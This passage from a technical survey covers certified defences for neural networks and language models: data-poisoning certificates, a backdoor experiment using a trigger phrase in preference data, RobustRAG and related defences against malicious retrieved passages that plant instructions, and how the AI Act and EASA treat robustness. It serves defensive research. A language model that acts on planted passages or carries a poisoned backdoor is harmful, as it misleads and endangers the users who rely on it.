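| MNIST, 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST, 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 pictures | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
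| CIFAR-10, 50,000 pictures | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| German traffic signs, 39,209 pictures | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs, 39,209 pictures | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

The number of certified changes cannot exceed half the number of parts. Using more parts raises this limit but leaves each network with fewer examples. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, each network trains on only about 200 images, and the votes become too divided to certify much.

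*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that this trade-off is hard to avoid. It conjectures that if a task takes *n* clean examples to learn, the number of poisoned examples that a dataset of *N* can tolerate is at most proportional to *N*/*n*. If so, voting over parts is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the networks need no more examples to learn than the most data-efficient method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by reusing each example in several parts according to a fixed plan.

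Certification is easier if the attacker can change only the labels. Each network can then learn visual features from all the pictures and use the labels in its own part only for the final step. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified predictions against a median of 392 changed labels, at an accuracy of 89.02%.

Even this figure assumes, pessimistically, that a single changed label can turn a network's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many changed labels each vote can withstand, then find the fewest changes an attacker would need to alter the overall result. Suppose ten networks vote 8 to 2. The ordinary formula certifies two changed labels. But if turning any one network takes 40 changed labels, an attacker needs 120 to force a tie, so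 119 are safe. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this method certified up to 26.5% more changed labels in the median than 1,000 parts under the ordinary formula. The main results are for idealised networks of infinite width, for which an exact calculation is possible.

### From labels to generated text

A group of language models could vote on every token of a reply in the same way, but a vote of 70, 20 and 10 protects a token against 24 changes only if the text before it stays the same. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, give the example of a laboratory instruction that begins "Add 2.3g". If an attacker changes "Add" to "Pipette", the models vote on the quantity after a different beginning, so their votes after "Add" no longer guarantee the quantity. A detail such as "2.3g" may also consist of several tokens, each with its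 own vote.

The solution is to certify the reply one token at a time, from the beginning. If *k* changes to the data cannot alter the first token, the models vote on the second after the same text as they would have without the changes, and so on. The whole passage can withstand as many changes as its weakest token, so if three tokens can withstand 24, 30 and 3 changes, the passage can withstand 3.

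Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability. It is stricter than many uses require, because it treats a harmless rewording as a failure. Cleaning advice can safely begin with "You should" or "To sanitize", but advice to mix bleach with ammonia could poison someone. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also define validity, which means that an attacker cannot induce a particular harmful output.

Their method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many parts an attacker must corrupt to make a chosen token win. In the vote of 70, 20 and 10, suppose the harmful token has 10 votes. The attack that corrupts the fewest parts moves votes from the leader to the harmful token. After 30 corrupted parts the count is 40, 20 and 40, and one more breaks the tie in the harmful token's favour. The token with 20 votes would need only 25 corrupted parts to tie with the leader.

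The benefit is greater when harmless tokens split the vote. If two harmless tokens have 45 votes each and a harmful one has 10, the ordinary formula certifies nothing because the leaders are tied. The harmful token still has to overtake both. Corrupting 23 parts can raise it to 33 votes, but one of the harmless tokens will still have at least 34, so an attacker has to corrupt 24 parts to make the harmful token win.

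The algorithm as printed contains an error. It returns the number of votes at which the harmful token catches up (40 in the first example) instead of the number of parts an attacker must corrupt to get it there (30). Anyone using the algorithm has to subtract the token's original votes, or it will issue false certificates. The error makes no difference when the harmful token starts with no votes.

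To certify against a harmful phrase, the system calculates this number for each of its tokens, assuming the earlier ones have already appeared. Ghitu and Wicker then take the smallest of these numbers, which is valid but needlessly cautious. The attacker must win the vote on every token to produce the phrase, so if the tokens need 5, 30 and 12 corrupted parts, the phrase needs at least 30 rather than 5. A more serious limit is that the certificate covers only one exact wording and, like VALID's bound on a single reply, does not rule out the same advice in other words.

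### Tool calls and preference training

Validity is easier to define when the possible outputs form a short list, as when an AI agent must choose which software tool to call. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of calls to 150 tools into 500 parts and trained a copy of a one-billion-parameter language model on each part. They counted a call to any tool other than the one the system had chosen as harmful. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to induce such a call. With 500 parts, the highest possible figure is about 250.

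The system chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. Because every alternative tool counted as harmful, the test was close to an ordinary stability test. The guarantee does not cover poison in the original training data, because all 500 copies started from the same pretrained model and such poison would affect every vote.

Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them all at once would restore the speed but take far more hardware. When Ghitu and Wicker trained only the last three layers of each copy, requests took about a sixth of the time, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 changes.

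Long replies add further delay, because every model must vote on one token before any can continue. The models can instead vote on short phrases. Voting on five-token phrases gave similar validity guarantees with about a fifth of the computation. Much longer phrases would split the votes among slightly different wordings. Later phrases often had stronger certificates than earlier ones, partly because the models tended to give the same stock refusals.

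Ghitu and Wicker also certified preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies which kind people prefer. They divided a standard dataset into 20 parts and tested three models with one to four billion parameters. The table gives the average number of tokens, counted from the start of a reply, that an attacker provably could not change. These figures are for run-off voting, in which all the models choose again between the two leading tokens.

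| Model | 1 changed example | 5 changed examples | 9 changed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.09 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| Gemma2-2B | 8.31 | 3.18 | 0.78 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 7.96 | 4.52 | 1.30 |

A stable beginning of eight tokens is shorter than most sentences, and it withstands only one changed example. When the harmful outputs were the dataset's own unsafe replies, validity was certified for an average of 20 to 25 tokens against one changed example and 8 to 9 tokens against nine.

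A stronger guarantee covers at least 21 tokens against nine changes, but it applies only if the attacker must succeed on many prompts with the same poisoned data. Ghitu and Wicker motivate this requirement with a user who asks "Are you sure?" after receiving harmful advice, so the attack fails unless the model repeats the advice. But a user may act on the first reply without asking.

They also tested a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that the words "What do you think?" would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. Where the attack worked best, it succeeded 40% to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the vote. The vote did better in all 24 comparisons.

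This improvement is a test result, not a guarantee, because with a tenth of the data poisoned, every part almost certainly contained poisoned examples and the certificates did not apply. Shorter training may also explain some of the difference. The single model was trained for 5,000 steps, but each of the 20 voting models was trained for only 250 and had less opportunity to learn the backdoor. A single model trained for 250 steps would have been a useful comparison.

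### Answering from each passage separately

Many chatbots search the web or a database and add the most relevant passages to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker who gets a page into the search results can plant a false claim or an instruction to the model. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each passage separately and then combines the answers. One malicious passage can therefore corrupt only one of the separate answers, much as PatchCleanser's masks isolate a sticker.

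For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. This works poorly for free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG therefore combines short answers by their keywords:

1. The model answers from each passage, or replies "I don't know" if the passage is no help.
2. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
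3. It discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
4. The model answers the question again, using only the remaining keywords and none of the passages.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, one of them malicious, and keeps keywords that appear in at least two answers. Seven of the nine clean answers contain "Everest", so the attacker cannot remove it. "Fuji" appears only in the malicious answer, so the system discards it. "Nepal", "Tibet" and "Himalayas" each appear in exactly one clean answer, so the attacker can get any of them kept by repeating it in the malicious passage. This makes eight possible sets of keywords. The certifier runs the last step on all eight, and the question counts as certified if the model answers correctly every time.

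Keywords lose too much information for longer texts, so for these RobustRAG adds up the probabilities the model gives each possible next token when it reads each passage separately. A probability cannot exceed 1, so one malicious passage can reduce the top token's lead by at most 1. If the lead is too small, the system uses the token the model would have chosen without any passages, which the attacker cannot influence. The certifier follows every token sequence an attack could produce and takes the worst resulting text.

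The table shows results for the language model Llama 2, with seven billion parameters. The certified figures assume one malicious passage among ten.

| Questions | How RobustRAG combines answers | Clean accuracy without a defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, multiple choice | Majority vote | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| News, short answers | Keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
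| News, short answers | Token probabilities | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | Keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | Token probabilities | 57% | 53% | 36% |

Each test used only 100 questions, so the certified figures for short answers have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Under two known attacks, the keyword version answered 55% to 64% of the short-answer questions correctly. Its accuracy under the worst possible attack is therefore between the 31% to 34% in the table and that range.

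The clean accuracy is close to that of an undefended system, and in tests with another model, answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long with the defence. However, because the system reads passages separately, it struggles with questions that require combining facts from several passages, a problem that Xiang and colleagues leave to future work.

Certified accuracy also falls as the attacker controls more passages. It reaches zero when five of the ten are malicious, because the useful clean passages can no longer outnumber them. Xiang and colleagues argue that a small number of malicious passages is realistic for web search, since it is hard to get several sites into the top results. This argument is weaker for obscure questions than for popular ones, because there are few legitimate pages to fill those results.

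Like PatchCleanser's certificates, these apply only to test cases, because calculating them requires clean passages and the correct answer.

### Later defences for retrieved documents

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep more of the information in the documents. The model again answers from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another, preferring those that the search engine ranked higher. The main model then reads this set together. When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies, this method scored 80.1 out of 100, and the keyword version of RobustRAG scored 61.2. With a malicious instruction in the top document, the scores were 77.9 and 60.4.

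Its guarantee needs more assumptions. The attacker may control at most a fifth of the documents, and the contradiction checker must rarely make mistakes. The chance of selecting a malicious document then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. But with *m* clean documents, the checker's rate of false contradictions must be below 1/(2*m*), which is 6.25% for eight documents and about 0.6% for 80. The theorem also assumes a limit on how often the checker misses a real contradiction, but an attacker would search for wording that it misses.

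In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object to the computation needed to run the language model once per passage. Their system forms many small combinations of passages and represents the meaning of each as a list of numbers. It then finds the smallest region that contains more than half of the combinations and uses the combination at its centre. This works only if most combinations are clean. With ten passages taken in pairs, 28 of the 45 pairs are clean if two passages are malicious, but only 21 if three are.

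Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on one dataset with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned. Their theorem limits how far an attack can move the numerical representation, but it does not guarantee the model's answer stays the same because, for example, replacing "Everest" with "Fuji" might move the representation only slightly.

In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) also look for outliers, using the internal state of a second language model. They measure how each document shifts that state and discard the documents whose shifts differ from those of the majority. They prove that this removes every poisoned document if fewer than half of the documents are poisoned and the poisoned ones shift the state differently enough from the clean ones. An operator cannot check this second condition without knowing which documents are poisoned, and Quan and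 colleagues acknowledge that some false documents may not meet it. RobustRAG's certificates depend only on the number of malicious passages, not on what those passages look like.

That number depends on the search. Xiang and colleagues suggest defending the search stage as well, so that fewer malicious passages reach RobustRAG. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) presents two defences for this stage and gives a sufficient condition for one of them, RAGPart, to be robust.

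## What the certificates share, where they differ and which deployment each suits

The table compares the nine cases. A "run" is one execution of the base model, and "labels only" means the certifier needs the model's answers but not its parameters.

| Case | Behaviour guaranteed | Inputs covered | Strength | Object certified | Cost per query | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on every layer | Label stays the same | Every picture within a set distance | Certain | The network itself | One run for Lipschitz networks, up to many minutes for branch-and-bound | Parameters |
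| Gaussian noise | Label stays the same | Every picture within a Euclidean radius | Stated confidence, often 99.9% | Voting system | About 100 runs for a label, 10,000 or more for a certificate | Labels only |
| Masks against stickers | System returns the right label | Every sticker up to a set size on a test picture | Certain | Masking system | 36 runs or more | Labels only |
| Listed synonyms | Label stays the same | Every combination of listed substitutes | Certain with bounds, stated confidence with votes | Network or voting system | About two runs with intervals, many with votes | Parameters for bounds, labels for votes |
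| Changed words | Label stays the same | Every text within a set number of word changes | Stated confidence | Voting system | Thousands of runs | Labels only |
| Text added to harmful requests | Filter still flags the request | Every addition of up to *d* tokens | Certain, if the filter flags the unaltered request | Filter that also checks shortened prompts | *d* + 1 runs for text at the end, far more for scattered tokens | Labels only |
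| Chatbot on one subject | Each forbidden reply stays improbable | Every prompt | Certain limit on a probability | Chatbot with its guide model | One to *T* replies, plus a small model | Token probabilities |
| Failure rates | Failures stay below a limit | Prompts from a stated distribution | Average rate, at a stated confidence | The system as tested | None after the test, though conformal filters score every claim | Answers only |
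| Tampered data | Answer stays the same, or a harmful output does not appear | A set number of changed training examples or malicious passages | Certain, if training and answering are repeatable | Group of models, or a system that reads passages separately | One run per part or passage | Control of training, or of how the model reads passages |

Certificates for rotations work like those for Gaussian noise, with angles in place of distances.

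The methods also differ in when an operator obtains the certificate, which the table does not show. Lipschitz networks and smoothed classifiers can issue one with each answer, even for an input that an attacker has already changed. PatchCleanser and RobustRAG can certify only test cases, so their operators know how often the guarantee held in testing, but not whether it holds for a particular input in service. When erase-and-check lets a prompt through in service, the operator knows that the filter would not flag any text made by erasing up to *d* tokens from the end of the prompt. A measured failure rate gives no information about any single reply.

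### Five mechanisms

Four of the six language cases use mechanisms that researchers first developed for other networks, mostly image classifiers. The other two, the chatbot's guide model and the sampled failure rates, use little from vision research.

Bounding every layer was first used on image classifiers and small aircraft-control networks. It also works for synonym substitutions, because the vectors for a word's substitutes can be enclosed by a range of values for each coordinate. It is the only one of the five methods that depends on the network's internal calculations, which is why depth and attention weaken it.

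Voting over noise needs no such calculation. Its proof depends only on how much the randomly altered copies of two inputs overlap, whether those copies are noisy pictures or texts with missing words. The method works with any random change whose overlap can be calculated, so it was easy to extend from images to text.

A third group of methods hides or isolates whatever the attacker has tampered with. Image methods that mask parts of a picture were the model for prompt methods that erase tokens. A vote among predictions from separate bands of a picture uses the same arithmetic as a vote among models trained on separate parts of a training set. RobustRAG similarly isolates each retrieved passage. Random masking and deletion of words belong partly to this group, because they hide the attacked words in some copies of the text and then take a vote.

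These methods differ in how many clean versions of the input they need, and those that need fewer require more of the base model. A majority vote needs most versions to be free of tampering. Erase-and-check needs only one, but it raises more false alarms. PatchCleanser also needs only one mask that covers the sticker, and it protects every label, but the classifier must be right under all 666 pairs of masks.

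Comparison with a trusted reference model began with generative models, first to prevent copying and then to keep chatbots on topic. It works for text because a sensible reference model gives most long replies a tiny probability. It would be useless for an ordinary image classifier. With ten equally common labels, a reference model that ignored the picture would give each label a probability of 10%, which is too high to set a useful limit.

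Sampling suits generated text because it requires only a source of prompts and a judge for the responses, with no need to define a "small change" to a prompt.

### Why the behaviour decides the method

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a guarantee that the label stays the same is close to what its user wants. For free text, the same guarantee is too strict, because it counts a harmless rewording as a failure, and it is also hard to obtain. If each token of a 100-token reply independently had a 99% chance of being provably stable, only about 37% of replies would be provably stable throughout.

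Stability is also too weak a guarantee, because a model can give the same harmful reply every time. With a jailbreak, there may be no earlier acceptable reply to preserve. The certificate therefore has to limit which replies the system can produce.

Developers can apply the vision methods to a language model by reducing its output to a label, as a filter does when it accepts or blocks a request. The guarantee then covers only that decision. Developers who need a guarantee about the text itself can bound the probability of particular replies, which requires a reference model, or bound the rate of bad replies, which does not cover attackers who choose their prompts.

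The choice of method also depends on the length of the output. Voting suits short answers and choices from a list, because longer replies can be worded in more ways, while reference models suit longer replies, because VALID's limits are weak for short ones.

### Deployments that end in a label

For a vehicle camera that reads road signs, a sticker certificate fits the threat better than a small Euclidean radius, because an attacker can reach the sign but not the individual pixels. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, surveyed 17 certified defences in 2023. The best needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. PatchCleanser takes 0.67 seconds per picture, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about nine metres. The faster version takes 0.08 seconds, or about one metre of travel, but certifies fewer pictures.

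Most of these defences also assume one sticker covering about 2% of the picture. Xiang and colleagues point out that a sticker takes up more of the picture as the car approaches. At half the distance it covers four times the area, so 2% becomes 8%. Cropping the picture to the sign and rescaling it would keep the sticker's share constant, but the car must first find the sign. ObjectSeeker, a 2022 method, certifies object detectors against stickers that hide an object, even when the sticker's size and shape are unknown.

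The main gap is between certifying a label and certifying how the car behaves. A vehicle also has to track objects, locate itself and plan a route, and the defences in the survey certify only parts of its perception. Xiang and colleagues leave open whether certifying the whole system would be harder, because it is more complex, or easier, because it could fall back on depth measurements when the camera's certificate fails. Bound propagation is better suited to small control networks that take a few measurements as input, like those for aircraft collision avoidance.

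Random word deletion suits a spam filter because spam remains recognisable after heavy deletion. The main limitation is that a typical certificate covers changes to only ten or so words, and spammers, who write the whole message, can easily change more.

The certificate is more useful against a campaign that sends thousands of slightly different copies. If the filter certifies one copy as spam to a radius of ten edits, it is guaranteed to label every message within ten edits of that copy as spam. The operator can run the vote once and then only measure edit distances, which takes far less computation than the vote's thousands of runs per message.

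A filter for harmful requests needs to protect only the "harmful" label, so erase-and-check suits it better than a majority vote. It works best where users can add text only at the end of a fixed request, because each extra token then requires only one more check. Since the certified detection rate depends only on the filter, an operator should improve the filter before raising *d*. The main drawbacks are that the certificate does not cover reworded requests and that the method raises false alarms on ordinary ones.

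An agent that calls software tools also chooses from a list, so voting over parts of the training data can protect that choice. Ghitu and Wicker's median certificate of 249 changed examples is large enough to matter, given how few poisoned documents an attack may need. But they tested only which tool the agent called. An agent can call the right payment tool and still give it the wrong recipient or amount, because these details are generated as text rather than chosen from a list.

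The certificate also does not cover instructions that an attacker hides in a web page the agent reads while working. Ordinary access control partly protects against these. An agent without permission to make payments can't make any, whatever it reads, even if the model has no certificate. The operator can then concentrate the compute-heavy voting on the few tools that could do serious harm.

### Deployments that end in text

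VALID suits a medical assistant that should discuss only medicine, because its limit holds for every prompt. It mainly lacks a guarantee that the medical answers are good. Estimating a failure rate on a sample of questions, for example from the patients the assistant is meant to serve, partly addresses this.

A certificate for one component may not hold once another is added, so the operator has to sample the complete system, with VALID in place. Suppose the language model alone gives bad advice in 1% of its replies, and VALID refuses 10% of the replies, none of them bad. Of the replies that patients receive, about 1.1% now contain bad advice. The effect is small here, but it grows as the system refuses more good answers.

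For a service that answers questions from documents, the right certificate depends on who might cause the error. If outsiders can plant pages in the search results, RobustRAG limits the damage that a set number of malicious passages can do. It suits short factual questions that several passages answer independently. It mainly falls short on questions that require combining facts from different passages, such as comparing a contract with a later amendment.

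If the service searches only a company's own trusted files, the more likely problem is a claim that the files do not support. A conformal filter can limit how often such claims reach the user, but it may delete most of the answer. It cannot replace RobustRAG where attackers can add documents, because its proof assumes that new answers resemble the calibration answers. Using both would require calibrating the filter on RobustRAG's answers, and the conformal guarantee would still not cover an attack.

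A pre-release audit usually has to cover many behaviours of a large model without access to its parameters. Sampling is the only one of the five mechanisms that can do this for free-form text with a modest amount of compute.

An auditor who checks 100 behaviours, each at 95% confidence, should expect up to five of the limits to be false. To have 95% confidence that all 100 limits hold, the auditor can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, which leaves 0.05% for each. For a failure limit of 1%, the number of trials without a failure needed per behaviour then rises from 299 to 757. If the developer uses the failures to improve the model, the next audit needs fresh prompts, because the model may have learned the old ones. The main gap in the audit's coverage is that real users send different prompts, and attackers look for the ones it missed.

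### Models that combine pictures and text

A multimodal model uses separate networks, called encoders, to turn a picture and a text into lists of numbers, then merges the lists and writes a reply from the result. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, conclude that certificates apply most naturally to the individual encoders. Researchers have extended randomized smoothing to these encoders and begun to certify prompts for medical models that read images. Certifying the whole chain, from merging the inputs to writing text and following instructions, remains difficult.

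A certificate for an image encoder does not extend to the model's reply. It may guarantee that the encoder still recognises a panda after a small change to the picture, but the rest of the model receives the encoder's full numerical output, which has shifted slightly. That shift can change the first token of the reply and so the rest of it. A certificate for small changes also does not protect against an attacker who writes a legible instruction inside the picture.

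Jain and colleagues discuss guarantees that predictions stay the same under a limited change to the input. Two of the other mechanisms do not depend on how the model merges its inputs. Sampling works for any model whose answers a judge can assess, and *Lumos* already uses it for questions about driving scenes. VALID's proof also holds when the prompt includes a picture, provided the guide model receives neither the picture nor the text. The limit on each forbidden reply would then apply to every picture an attacker could submit. But Emde and colleagues tested only text, and a guide that does not receive the picture may reject good descriptions of unusual scenes.

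### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) names several threats that certificates address, including adversarial examples and tampered training data. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. The article does not set a certified radius or require a mathematical proof.

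A certificate could serve as evidence for the "prevent" part of this duty, but it would not show that the provider can detect or respond to an attack. Article 15 also allows providers to achieve robustness through backup systems or fail-safe plans, and a smoothed classifier that abstains and hands the case to a person would qualify. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions. For a certified voting system, this would be the accuracy of the vote, which may be well below that of the base model.

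These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, sets new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, which include those on medical devices.

The regulation attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards. Systems of a type already on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as their design does not change significantly. The regulation also confirms that a system that meets the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

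The Act therefore affects the seven deployments differently. A spam filter will rarely count as high-risk. A medical assistant may be high-risk if it is legally a medical device that needs an independent assessment. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under their own safety laws, which are to include requirements corresponding to the Act's.

Aviation has the most detailed guidance on formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about a system. Existing aviation software standards are insufficient for AI because data rather than written requirements drive its development, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed this in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024), which asks applicants to verify a model's robustness to rare situations, inputs outside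 its intended conditions, and adversarial cases. The Concept Paper describes formal methods as a promising way to do this, but says they appear limited to "local evaluations".

Each certificate for an image classifier covers a small region around one input. EASA also wants evidence that a system is stable across all the conditions in which it will operate. Local certificates can contribute to that evidence if the applicant draws the inputs at random from those conditions. If all of 1,000 randomly drawn pictures receive a certificate, the applicant can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of such pictures would not receive one. This combines a worst-case guarantee around each picture with a statistical guarantee across pictures. It is weaker than a proof for the entire operating range, but bound propagation can already provide it for small networks.

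The Concept Paper also gives formal methods a role after training. Engineers often convert a trained network to a different format or to less precise arithmetic so that it runs on aircraft hardware. EASA expects that specific verification methods, such as formal methods, will be needed to show that the converted network keeps its required properties. This check matters because a proof about the trained network may not hold for the converted one, and Murray shows that rounding can produce false certificates.

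EASA is still developing these rules. In November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal. In June 2026, the agency released a draft of Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, open for comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no person present.

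In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators in the meantime ask applicants how they verified a model's robustness and whether their evidence covers abnormal and rare conditions. The effort should match the risk, so a tool whose output someone else fully checks may need no separate approval. On this principle, a certificate would matter most where nobody can check the output in time.

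International standards deal with how to prove robustness rather than how robust a system must be. In the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical assessment methods. Part 2, published in 2023, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods. Such a standard can make two certifiers' results easier to compare, but a system's developer still has to justify the size and kind of change that the certificate covers.

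### Evidence of use

The documented industrial work is mostly in aviation. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods could support approval of machine-learning systems. They concluded that these methods can assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for several key objectives in EASA's Concept Paper. The project was theoretical and did not recommend particular tools.

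Commercial tools also exist. Slides from MLEAP, an EASA-commissioned research project on approving machine learning, describe one of the project's partners, Numalis, a company of 23 people in Montpellier that sells online software. The software uses formal methods to measure robustness and help customers prepare for compliance. Numalis lists aviation, defence, space, railways and health as its markets. The product shows that a supplier expects demand, but it is weak evidence that operators rely on certificates when their systems make decisions.
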